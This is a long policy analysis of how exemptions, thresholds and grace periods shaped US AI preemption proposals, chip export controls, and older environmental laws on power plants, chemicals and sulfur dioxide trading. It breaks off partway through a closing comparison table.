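On Monday evening, Blackburn joined Cantwell, Collins and Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, in proposing an amendment to remove the whole provision, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). She called the compromise language "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. She added Congress could not block state laws until it had passed its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy law.

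The Senate adopted the amendment removing the moratorium by 99 to 1 early on July 1, 2025. It then passed the rest of the bill by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, and Trump signed it on July 4, according to Inside Privacy. The moratorium had been the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, as Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) reported, but Republicans could pass their bill without it.

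### Why the carve-outs failed

The 99 to 1 vote is a poor measure of how many senators opposed the moratorium. Once Blackburn changed sides, the moratorium was likely to lose, and its supporters had little to gain by going on record against state laws that protect children. Brown and O'Brien report that the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, said that hours earlier it had looked as if the moratorium might survive.

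The exemptions covered the subjects Blackburn cared about and did not change between Sunday, when she welcomed the deal, and Monday, when she turned against it, so a lack of exemptions does not explain her change of mind. Lawyers and advocacy groups had examined the burden test in between. That timing and her complaint about the "current language" suggest that she had stopped trusting the wording. No exemption could have met her demand that Congress pass its own protections first, but she had accepted the deal on Sunday without them.

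Many other opponents would probably have voted against the pause however Cruz worded the exemption. Forty state attorneys general opposed it before the compromise, according to a statement by Cantwell published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), and Hawley planned his amendment three weeks before Blackburn announced her deal. Axios reported that some Republicans valued their own states' AI laws or worried about the broadband grants. The compromise kept the link to broadband money.

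Some of these opponents also thought the carve-outs were too narrow. Cantwell listed laws that were still at risk, including bans on rent-setting algorithms in Colorado and three cities, and a Montana law that lets candidates sue over election deepfakes. The exemption for criminal penalties would not have protected the Montana law, which relies on civil penalties. But carve-outs broad enough to satisfy every such objection would have left the moratorium with little to block.

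The evidence best supports a combination of these explanations. Opposition that did not depend on the carve-outs had brought the provision close to defeat, and Cruz then lost the support of the senator he had bargained with over distrust of the wording. He might have kept her support by dropping the burden test, but states could then have enforced laws aimed specifically at AI in the areas she had named. Even then, Collins, Hawley and the Democrats would have needed only two more Republicans to defeat the provision. The Senate never voted on the compromise, so nobody knows whether they had those votes.

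### The carve-outs in later proposals

In September 2025, Representative Baumgartner introduced another temporary moratorium, the *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). On December 11, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, and Trump's advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

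That draft was not to preempt state laws on child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure, or states' own purchase and use of AI. The infrastructure exemption did not extend to general permitting reforms. These carve-outs limited only the draft for Congress, and the order's sections on lawsuits and funding contain no exemption for child safety laws. The order does not mention voice and likeness, though it allows the advisers to add other topics.

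The advisers' proposal, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), came out in March and would have Congress preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". The burden test here helps define which laws Congress should preempt, whereas in the Cruz–Blackburn text it removed laws from an exemption. The proposal would spare general laws, including those that protect children and consumers, as well as state zoning laws and rules for a state's own use of AI. It would bar states from regulating AI development. It does not exempt state likeness laws by name, but suggests that Congress consider a federal law against unauthorized digital copies of a person's voice or appearance.

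The child safety carve-out may have shrunk between December and March. The December executive order spared "child safety protections" in state AI laws, whereas the March proposal refers to "generally applicable" laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. Lawfare notes that, on one reading of the proposal, Congress could preempt child safety laws written specifically for AI, such as a rule for chatbots used by minors. Blackburn's draft bill would keep any state child safety law that protects minors better than the federal bill does, regardless of the cost to AI companies.

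In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws on how developers build models, but leave states free to regulate how people use AI (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The preempted laws would include a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

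The shorter, three-year freeze still met opposition. In a letter described in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected to it. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Obernolte and Trahan put the safety rules for the most powerful models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a ban on "new substantive obligations" for AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The summary says the clause is aimed at the existing California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models, although the word "new" might suggest that it grandfathers laws already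 passed.

Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the FRONTIER Act would put federal rules in place of the state rules it displaced. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Developers would also have to report the theft of a model even if nobody had been hurt, a duty that California and New York left out of their final laws.

| Proposal | State child safety laws | State voice and likeness laws |
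|---|---|---|
| Cruz–Blackburn text, June 2025 | Exempt if general and not unduly burdensome to AI | Same condition |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Exempt from the proposed law, but not from lawsuits or funding limits | Not mentioned |
| White House proposal, March 2026 | General laws exempt; AI-specific ones uncertain | No exemption by name; possible federal law |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Exempt | Not named; general laws and rules for users exempt |

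### Preemption in December 2026

Congress has still not passed a preemption law. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already displace conflicting state laws like Colorado's AI Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to displace state laws. Colorado had already replaced its act with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI. In Utah, a bill on frontier models died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to oppose it. The administration may therefore be influencing state laws without a statute, although legislators in both states could have had their own reasons.

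Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November. On November 19, Trahan released a new outline of the FRONTIER Act with "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it protected people more than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, so the new version would need at least four Republican votes to reach 60, and then Trump's signature.

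Floor preemption would meet the states' main objection, but it would give up much of what companies want from a federal law. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told a panel on December 1 that the real question was whether there would be "a harmonized national approach" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). With a floor, a developer would still have to follow stricter rules in any state that adopted them. Courts or officials would also have to decide which state laws were "more protective", and Trahan has not yet published the text they would rely on to decide.

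## Chip export rules: designing below a threshold and buying before a deadline

The US Commerce Department writes export rules for AI chips under powers that Congress has already given it, so the thresholds and delays in these rules are not concessions bargained for votes, like those in a statute. They still show how companies respond to a compute threshold or a grace period. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, twice designed products that fell just below a US limit, and Chinese companies repeatedly bought chips ahead of restrictions they expected.

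### The two-part test of October 2022

The first broad restrictions came in October 2022, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau, which is the Commerce Department's export control agency, began to require a license for sending certain chips to China and said it would refuse most applications. A chip needed a license only if it met both of these conditions:

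- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions.
- It had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved.

A chip reaches a score of 4,800 if it performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and its interconnect (the link to other chips) runs at exactly 600 GB/s. It therefore narrowly met both conditions, while the newer H100 exceeded them easily.

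Nvidia cut the A100's interconnect speed to 400 GB/s, left its processing power unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. It then did the same to the H100 and called it the H800. A chip needed a license only if it met both the processing and interconnect thresholds, so Nvidia could sell the H100's full processing power in China without one.

| Chip | Processing score | Interconnect (GB/s) | Under the 2022 test | Under the 2023 test |
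|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Allowed until April 2025 |

### What the slower link cost

Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging results. If each training step on H100s took 100 milliseconds of calculation and 20 milliseconds of data exchange, the exchange would take 45 milliseconds on H800s. The whole step would then take 145 milliseconds instead of 120, or about 21 percent longer. Engineers can hide much of this delay by letting the chips calculate while the data is moving.

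Experts told Reuters in May 2023 that the Chinese versions of Nvidia's chips might take 10 to 30 percent longer on some AI tasks. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) similarly described some unrestricted chips as offering "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

The Chinese company DeepSeek later showed that the slower link did not have to matter much. Its engineers wrote software that let the chips calculate and exchange data at the same time. In December 2024 it reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly eight weeks. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the final run used a small cluster by the standards of American developers.

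### The 2023 test and the H20

The October 2023 rule removed the interconnect condition, as the National Law Review notes. Any data center chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed a license, however slow its interconnect. The rule also added a test of performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

Without the density test, Nvidia could have split a powerful processor into several small ones. A chip with a score of 4,000 would fall below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could install more of them. But the rule also restricted any data center chip with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. If the 4,000-score chip measured 400 square millimeters, its density would be 10, so it would be restricted.

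The Bureau of Industry and Security created a second, milder tier for less powerful chips. An exporter could send these to China after notifying the bureau, which had 25 days to object. For data center chips, this tier began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The rule exempted chips scoring below 4,800 that were neither designed nor marketed for data centers, including many gaming products.

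Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. It fell just below both entry points to the milder tier, so Nvidia didn't have to notify the bureau. The first redesign, the H800, had kept all of the H100's processing power, but a buyer needed almost seven H20s to match one H100.

The H20 was much better at running finished models than at training them. A chip that generates text has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so memory speed often matters more than processor speed. The H20's memory ran at about 4,000 GB/s, faster than the H100's 3,350, and Nvidia had restored the interconnect to 900 GB/s. The 2023 test didn't measure memory or interconnect speed, but the Trump administration closed this gap in April 2025 by requiring a license for the H20 too.

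### Orders placed before restrictions

When companies asked for longer notice of new rules, the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that more notice would reduce confusion and improve compliance. But it said a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. It set a 30-day delay for most of the 2023 changes.

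The bureau also rejected a commenter's request for a kind of grandfather clause, which would have kept certain license exceptions, including one for replacement parts, available for items that exporters had lawfully shipped before October 7, 2022. It refused because Chinese facilities needed parts to keep such items running. Such a refusal can make it less worthwhile to stockpile equipment before a deadline, since the owner may be unable to repair it.

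Chinese companies ordered Nvidia chips early because they expected tighter rules. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the orders, reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of chips. About $1 billion was for some 100,000 A800s due that year, and the rest was for delivery in 2024. In late October, the US government told Nvidia that the new restrictions applied to its main data center chips immediately instead of in mid-November, so most of the 2024 deliveries probably never took place.

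Buyers had more warning about high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling it from Samsung, and that China had accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's revenue from it in the first half of the year. The United States restricted exports of the memory that December. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that Huawei had accumulated 13 million stacks before the ban, enough for about 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C chips. Samsung has not confirmed the estimate.

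Chinese companies also ordered large numbers of H20s before the April 2025 restriction. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites reports by Reuters and The Information that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s to China in 2024, worth $12 billion, and that Chinese companies had ordered another 1.3 million, worth $16 billion, before the restriction. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wanted stricter controls, but the figures are not its own.

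Buyers received fewer chips than they ordered. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter when the restriction began. At about $12,000 a chip, that is roughly 380,000 chips, less than a third of the reported orders.

Trade statistics are firmer evidence than reports of orders but harder to interpret. According to Anthropic, China imported $3.2 billion of chipmaking machines from the Netherlands between January and August 2023, almost twice as much as a year earlier. New Dutch restrictions began that September. Some of the increase could have been for factories that Chinese companies would have built anyway.

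### The exception for small orders

The Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule" in its last week in office, in January 2025. The rule would have required a license to send advanced chips to any country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts the quota for most countries at a total processing score of 790 million, or about 50,000 high-end chips. Close allies had no quota, and China remained subject to the older restrictions.

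The rule let a buyer outside China and other restricted countries receive chips with a total score of up to 26.9 million a year without a license, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. That equals about 1,700 H100s, which score 15,824 each. These chips did not count toward the quota for the buyer's country. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says that most chip orders were below this limit, so the exception would have spared officials and small buyers much paperwork. But most orders can be a small share of the chips, because a single large data center may buy tens of thousands.

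Officials justified the limit in a notice to exporters, *New BIS License Type C75*, saying it was well below what a developer needs to train the most advanced models. The arithmetic mostly supports this. In a year, 1,700 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed would perform about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, and about 4 percent of the largest known training run.

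The obvious risk was that one buyer would pose as many. The Bureau of Industry and Security had partly anticipated this. It counted a buyer's purchases from all sellers together, required the buyer to certify that it was within the limit, and excluded sales through distributors or to any company with a Chinese parent. But the limit applied separately to each company that owned chips, so a smuggler could get around it by setting up new companies. Thirty shell companies could together have bought 51,000 H100s, more than a country's quota. The exporter had up to 30 days after shipping to send the buyer's certificate to the bureau, so officials might have discovered a false one only after the chips had left.

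Anthropic valued an order of 1,700 H100s at about $40 million and urged the government to lower the limit. As evidence of smuggling, it cited a $390 million case in Singapore over servers containing Nvidia chips. It also cited 53,000 chips that passed through South Korea, but those were worth $12 million in total, or about $226 each, so few can have been advanced AI chips. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #H100* reports that officials considered a limit of about 500. A smuggler would then have needed about 100 shell companies to match a country's quota, which is harder but still possible.

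Nobody learned how well the AI Diffusion Rule's safeguards worked, because the Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Companies did not have to comply until two days later, 120 days after the rule's publication, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the rule as defunct in its entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*.

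The withdrawal removed both the quotas and the exception to them. A company in Singapore without a Chinese parent could again buy any number of H100s without a license, so a buyer using a shell company there no longer had to split an order.

### H200 sales to China

The U.S. government then began allowing sales that its own thresholds would have stopped. In August 2025, it agreed to license sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October.

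In December, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, calculated that both chips scored almost ten times the control threshold for processing performance. The calculation appears to use the score of 1,600 at which the density test begins. The chips score about 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold.

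Under the January 2026 policy, according to the Compute Law Blog, officials consider applications case by case for chips shipped directly from the United States to China if the chips have a processing score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200, at 15,824 and 4,800 GB/s, is well within both limits. Nvidia could design a chip just below the limits, but it would gain less than it did with the H800, because officials can still refuse a license.

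In February 2026, Nvidia said the US government had approved small amounts of H200 sales. The company said it had not yet earned any revenue from them and didn't know whether China would let the chips in. As of late 2026, it is unclear how many H200s Chinese companies have received under the policy.

### How much computing power got through

The table converts the reported quantities into the number of H100s with the same total processing score. It treats the H20 purely as a training chip, which understates its value for running models.

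| Gap | Reported quantity | Equivalent in H100s | Main weakness of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 orders for 2023 | 100,000 chips | About 32,000 | Unnamed sources; orders, not deliveries |
| H20 shipments in 2024 | 1 million chips | About 150,000 | Press estimate |
| H20 sales just before the 2025 restriction | About 380,000 chips | About 57,000 | Calculated from revenue and an average price |
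| Memory bought before December 2024 | 13 million stacks | Up to 1.3 million | Assumes Huawei can make enough processors |
| Small-order exception | No measured use | 1,700 per buyer per year | Government never enforced the rule |

Even the smallest reported quantity provided enough computing power to train a model that California and New York would regulate. At 40 percent of rated speed, 32,000 H100s can perform about 10^26 operations in three months, the amount at which both states begin to regulate a model. However, four companies shared the A800 orders, so one company may not have been able to use all the chips for a single model.

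The memory stockpile may be the largest gap, but its size is the least certain. Huawei needs a working processor for every set of memory stacks, and Anthropic cites a finding that only 20 percent of Huawei's earlier Ascend 910B chips were free of defects. Nor does a reliable count exist of H800s, the most powerful of the chips Nvidia redesigned for China.

The controls may still have slowed Chinese developers overall. Anthropic cites an Epoch AI analysis in which American developers increased their training compute about fivefold a year, and Chinese developers only threefold. At those rates, Chinese developers who started level with American developers would have less than a quarter as much compute after three years. But the Chinese slowdown began in late 2021, almost a year before the first of these chip rules, so the rules cannot have caused all of it.

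## What older laws show: power plants and chemicals

The US chip controls are four years old, and most laws on AI models are newer, so it is too early to measure how much harm their exemptions do over time. American environmental laws have a much longer record. In the 1970s, Congress exempted existing power plants from strict pollution standards and left existing chemicals on the market without review. In 1990, it gave existing power plants free permits to emit sulfur dioxide, a gas that damages lungs and causes acid rain. The exemptions lasted far longer than legislators expected, while the free permits did little harm.

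### Why old power plants stayed open

The Clean Air Act of 1970 led to national limits on sulfur dioxide from large new coal boilers, but not from existing ones. In 1977, Congress required new plants to remove up to 90 percent of the gas, which in practice meant installing scrubbers to clean the exhaust. Congress also created New Source Review, a permit process for new plants and substantially modified old ones.

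Richard Revesz, a law professor at New York University, described such exemptions as a way "to buy the support of existing sources", or at least to soften their opposition (Harvey 2016). The 1970 act passed almost unanimously, but the exemption may still have been necessary, because plant owners might have fought a stricter bill.

Legislators expected the exemption to matter less as old plants closed. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) notes that people at the time thought a plant would last about 30 years. Senator Howard Baker predicted in 1977 that most of the coal plants then over 20 years old would close within 5 to 20 years. But more than 40 percent of the coal boilers operating in 1977 were still in use in 2018.

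The exemption gave owners a reason to keep old plants open. Suppose an old plant costs 3 cents per kilowatt-hour to run, and that cost rises by 0.1 cents a year as the equipment wears out. A new plant would cost 4 cents, including construction, so the owner would replace the old one after 10 years. If the law adds 0.9 cents to the cost of the new plant only, the owner waits 19 years. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) cites an estimate of 0.73 to 0.98 cents for the pollution controls on a new coal plant, so 0.9 cents is realistic.

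An owner that closes an old plant can't transfer its exemption to a new one, so a stricter standard for new plants keeps the dirtiest plants in use. This can raise total pollution for a time if new plants would have been cleaner even without the law. The standard can also affect how much each plant runs, according to *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins 2005). Scrubbers are expensive to operate, and a 1993 study found that utilities cut output at new plants with scrubbers while running older plants harder.

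### When a repair makes an old plant new

Congress required old plants to meet the standards for new ones after a major modification that increases emissions, so that owners could not rebuild them piece by piece under the exemption. The EU's "significant change" test for high-risk AI systems has a similar purpose.

In 1975, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) excluded routine maintenance, repair and replacement from its definition of a modification. By the early 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003), engineers could refurbish a plant well enough to preserve its efficiency. Refurbishing was more profitable than building a new plant with pollution controls, so owners had a strong incentive to describe large overhauls as routine.

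The EPA challenged a major overhaul by Wisconsin Electric in 1988, and a court largely upheld its position in 1990. In 1999, the government sued seven utilities and the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, over work going back 15 to 20 years. It sought new pollution controls or immediate closure, plus fines of up to $27,500 a day for each violation. The companies replied that they had only done ordinary maintenance. By 2006, nine power companies had agreed to settlements involving $3.9 billion of control equipment (Hsu 2006). Enforcement thus secured some of the pollution controls that the exemption had let plants avoid, but more than two decades after the 1977 law.

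The trigger could also block useful work. In 2000, Detroit Edison proposed replacing worn turbine blades with redesigned ones that would save fuel and break down less often. An EPA official ruled that this was a major modification, partly because a more efficient plant might run more. The company went ahead only after agreeing not to increase the plant's output.

In 2003, the EPA issued a rule that would have counted equipment replacement as routine if it cost no more than 20 percent of the plant's capital cost in a year. The owner of a $1 billion plant could have spent $200 million every year without triggering the standards, and so replaced most of the plant within five years. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2006.

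A dispute over what counts as an "increase" in emissions reached the Supreme Court. Suppose a plant emits one ton of sulfur dioxide per hour, and a repair lets it run for 7,500 hours a year instead of 6,000. Its hourly emissions stay the same, but its yearly emissions rise by 1,500 tons. In 2007, the court allowed the EPA to count yearly emissions, so this repair could trigger New Source Review. The arguments continue, and in September 2025 an executive of the pipeline company Williams asked a House subcommittee for further reform (Gebbia 2025, *Statement of Mark Gebbia*).

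Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, make a legal and economic argument, not a statistical one, that moving the line between repair and modification cannot solve the problem. Counting more work as repair permits some useful upgrades that owners would otherwise avoid, as the Bush administration claimed in defense of its changes. But it also makes an old plant more valuable to keep, which discourages owners from replacing it with a cleaner one. Nash and Revesz conclude that an exemption without significant limits creates bad incentives and that fairness cannot justify it. In my earlier example, a fixed end date at year 10 would remove the reason to wait until year 19, and nobody would have to decide what counts as a repair.

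### What researchers measured

Stavins describes the earliest of the main studies, in which Gruenspecht (1982) estimated the effect of the stricter emission standards for new cars in 1981. Gruenspecht used data on car sales and scrapping to estimate how drivers respond to higher prices, and combined this with a separate estimate of how much the standards added to the price of a new car. By this estimate, sales of new cars fell by 2 to 5 percent over the first five years as people kept their old ones.

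As a result, carbon monoxide emissions were about 1 percent higher over the first four years than they would have been without the stricter standards, and hydrocarbon emissions were up to 2 percent higher. Nitrogen oxide emissions fell throughout. By 1990, the standards had cut carbon monoxide by 4.5 percent and hydrocarbons by 15 percent. These figures are model estimates, not measurements, but they suggest that an exemption does only temporary harm when the exempt products wear out fairly quickly. Gruenspecht calculated that paying owners $250 to scrap 15-year-old cars would have given better results.

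Later evidence on cars is more favorable to the standards. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities* finds that emissions per mile from new vehicles have fallen by more than 99 percent and attributes half to all of the decline to exhaust standards.

*Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) compares coal boilers exempt from New Source Review with boilers subject to it, accounting for differences in state sulfur rules. The exemption reduced a boiler's chance of closing in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 percent, which implies a drop from about 4 percent to 1.6 percent. If those rates held for 20 years, about 72 of every 100 exempt boilers would still be running, compared with 44 without the exemption. Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year.

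Bialek-Gregory and colleagues estimate the damage from the extra sulfur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. This estimate is less certain than the effect on closures. Their 2022 draft estimated $65 billion for 1998, so the result depends heavily on the method. Where a national cap limited total emissions, extra pollution from one plant may also have displaced pollution from another.

Bushnell and Wolfram's *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (2012) studied whether fear of losing the exemption made owners neglect old plants. As their 2006 draft explains, they compared plants without scrubbers, which had a lot to lose, with plants that already had them. The data covered nearly 900 coal units, and enforcement was tougher from 1998 to 2002.

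Owners of the vulnerable plants cut capital investment, by 6.1 percent in one of the draft's estimates. But the published article found no discernible effect on other inputs or on emissions. These results give little support to the industry's warning that enforcement would make plants less efficient. A longer period of strict enforcement might have done more damage, since neglected equipment can take years to fail.

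Old plants still had to follow some pollution rules despite the exemption. *Struggling for Context* (Oren, 2016) argues that accounts of the 1970 exemption as a tragic mistake pay too little attention to later rules that controlled existing plants. States must also meet national air quality standards, so if one type of source pollutes more, they have to make others pollute less, as Legal Planet's *The Sting in the Tail of the Clean Air Act* (2026) explains. But in 2004, 432 large coal boilers, with 45 percent of the capacity of all large units, still had no listed controls for either sulfur dioxide or nitrogen oxides, according to the National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006).

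### Sixty-two thousand existing chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical, so that the agency could review it. About 62,000 chemicals already in commerce stayed on the market without such a review. Any company could make them, including one that had never made them before.

The EPA could restrict an existing chemical, but it had to show that the chemical posed an "unreasonable risk" and then choose the least burdensome remedy. To order safety tests, it generally needed evidence that the chemical might be dangerous or that people were widely exposed to it, and for many chemicals it could not get that evidence without the tests.

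In the act's first four decades, the EPA used its main power over existing chemicals to restrict only five substances or families of substances: PCBs, chlorofluorocarbons, dioxin, asbestos and hexavalent chromium. Congress had ordered the action on PCBs. In 1989, after about ten years of preparation, the agency banned most asbestos products. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the EPA had not shown that it was the least burdensome option. The agency did not use that power against another chemical before Congress changed the law in 2016.

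Many of the 62,000 chemicals were probably harmless or hardly used, and other laws covered pesticides, drugs and workplace exposure, so the figure of five does not mean that thousands of dangerous chemicals escaped control. But without reviews, nobody could say how many dangerous ones remained. The exemption also had no natural end, because a chemical formula does not wear out as an old power plant does.

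The 2016 reform required the EPA to review existing chemicals in order of priority and judge their risks without considering cost. It removed the "least burdensome" test and made it easier for the agency to order safety studies. The EPA needed at least 20 high-priority reviews under way by the end of 2019 and had to finish each within three and a half years. Companies could no longer sell a new chemical until the agency had reached a decision on its safety.

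By the end of 2024, the EPA had issued final restrictions on five chemicals through the new process, including the form of asbestos still in use. But about 40,000 chemicals were in active commerce. At a rate of 20 every three and a half years, the EPA would need about 7,000 years to review them all, so the order in which it reviews them matters far more than formally ending the exemption.

In return for supporting the reform, industry also got a law that lets EPA decisions on a chemical override state restrictions. The law grandfathers state restrictions adopted before April 22, 2016, which helped Congress end the grandfather clause for chemicals.

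### Free permits under a cap

In 1990, Congress limited total sulfur dioxide emissions from power plants and divided the limit into one-ton allowances that companies could buy and sell. The goal was to cut yearly emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level, and the first phase covered the 263 dirtiest generating units (Stavins 2005, *Lessons Learned from SO2 Allowance Trading*).

Existing plants received most of their allowances free. The number depended mainly on how much fuel they had burned between 1985 and 1987, and owners kept receiving allowances even after a plant closed. Bialek and colleagues conclude that the free allowances therefore probably did not affect how much plants ran or when they closed.

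Suppose an old plant receives 10,000 free allowances a year, and each sells for $150. If the plant emits 10,000 tons, its owner pays nothing but gives up $1.5 million in sales. If removing a ton costs $100, the owner earns $50 by removing it and selling the allowance. If the owner closes the plant, it can sell all 10,000. The free allowances make the owner richer without rewarding it for polluting, whereas the exemption from New Source Review had value only while the old plant kept running.

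Congress also favored particular states. Plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio, which burned a lot of high-sulfur coal, shared 200,000 extra allowances a year from 1995 to 1999. When extra allowances come out of a fixed total, total emissions stay the same, but other companies receive fewer allowances and have to cut emissions more or buy more allowances. Some of the favors raised the total. From 2000 to 2009, the law allowed up to 530,000 bonus allowances a year on top of a basic cap of 8.9 million tons, an increase of up to about 6 percent.

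Joskow and Schmalensee (1998), in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, examined whether these gifts reflected the need for votes. Neither chamber voted on the allocation by itself, so they simulated votes between it and plausible alternatives, and the actual allocation won these simulated votes. They found clear signs that companies and states sought favors, but simple theories of vote buying could not explain who got what. These findings are consistent with the gifts having helped the law pass, but they do not show that any one of them saved it.

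The sulfur dioxide trading program met its goals. Power plants emitted about 16 million tons of sulfur dioxide in 1990 and about 10 million in 2004, even though they generated more electricity from coal. *An interim evaluation of sulfur dioxide emissions trading* (Schmalensee, Joskow and colleagues, 1998) found that the program beat its early targets at a lower cost than expected. *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) attributes much of the low cost to the earlier deregulation of railroads, which made it cheaper to ship low-sulfur coal from the West.

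### Data centers last, but models are replaced

Stavins expects exemptions for old equipment to do the most damage when it lasts a long time and newer versions are much cleaner. Data centers partly fit this description because their buildings, cooling systems and power connections can last for decades. A permanent exemption from a water or efficiency standard could therefore keep wasteful equipment in use, as exemptions did with coal plants.

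A modification trigger would also be hard to apply, because operators replace their chips every few years. New chips might raise a building's power use considerably, but an operator could still describe the work as routine. Legislators could avoid some of these disputes by tying the trigger to metered electricity or water use, or by giving the exemption an end date. New York's bill largely avoids the problem because its permanent rules also apply to exempt projects.

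Because data center capacity is growing fast, exempting existing data centers would do less harm than exempting existing coal plants did. If capacity doubled every three years and no data center closed, the exempt ones would make up a quarter of total capacity after six years. They could still strain the local grid or water supply.

A cap could work for data centers because officials can measure electricity and water use. Suppose a state allows 500 megawatts of new demand and reserves 100 for a favored project. Other developers then compete for the remaining 400, and the total stays at 500. Maine had no such cap, so exempting the Jay project would have added its full demand to whatever else the state allowed.

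The experience with power plants applies much less to AI models. Developers often replace a model within a year or two because customers want a better one, and a safety report costs little compared with training, so an exemption is unlikely to keep an outdated model in service for decades. Old coal plants were also the dirtiest, but the most capable AI models, which raise the greatest concern about catastrophic harm, are usually new. Older models can still be dangerous if their safeguards are weaker.

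When a law protects a design instead of a single product, the exemption for chemicals is a closer parallel than the one for power plants. The EU's exemption for older high-risk systems and its treatment of updated general-purpose models both work this way, so the protection can outlast the version that first qualified. Models with public weights can also stay in use indefinitely, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

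The acid-rain program offers little help with catastrophic risks from AI models. Officials can add up tons of sulfur dioxide, but they have no agreed unit for the danger a model poses. And if an exempt model helped someone cause a catastrophe, greater caution by other developers would not make up for it.

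## What each kind of concession does to coverage and enforcement

Exempt coal boilers did more lasting harm than exempt cars because they stayed in use for decades longer. The same reasoning applies to AI and data center laws, but it also matters whether companies can arrange their affairs to qualify for a concession, and whether officials can prove that a company doesn't qualify.

| Concession | Who escapes | For how long | How the gap changes | How easily companies can exploit it | What a regulator must prove |
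|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time for older models (EU) | Developers of models on the market before August 2025 | Until August 2027 | Shrinks as users move to newer models | Fairly easily, by upgrading an old model | That the model came from a new pre-training run |
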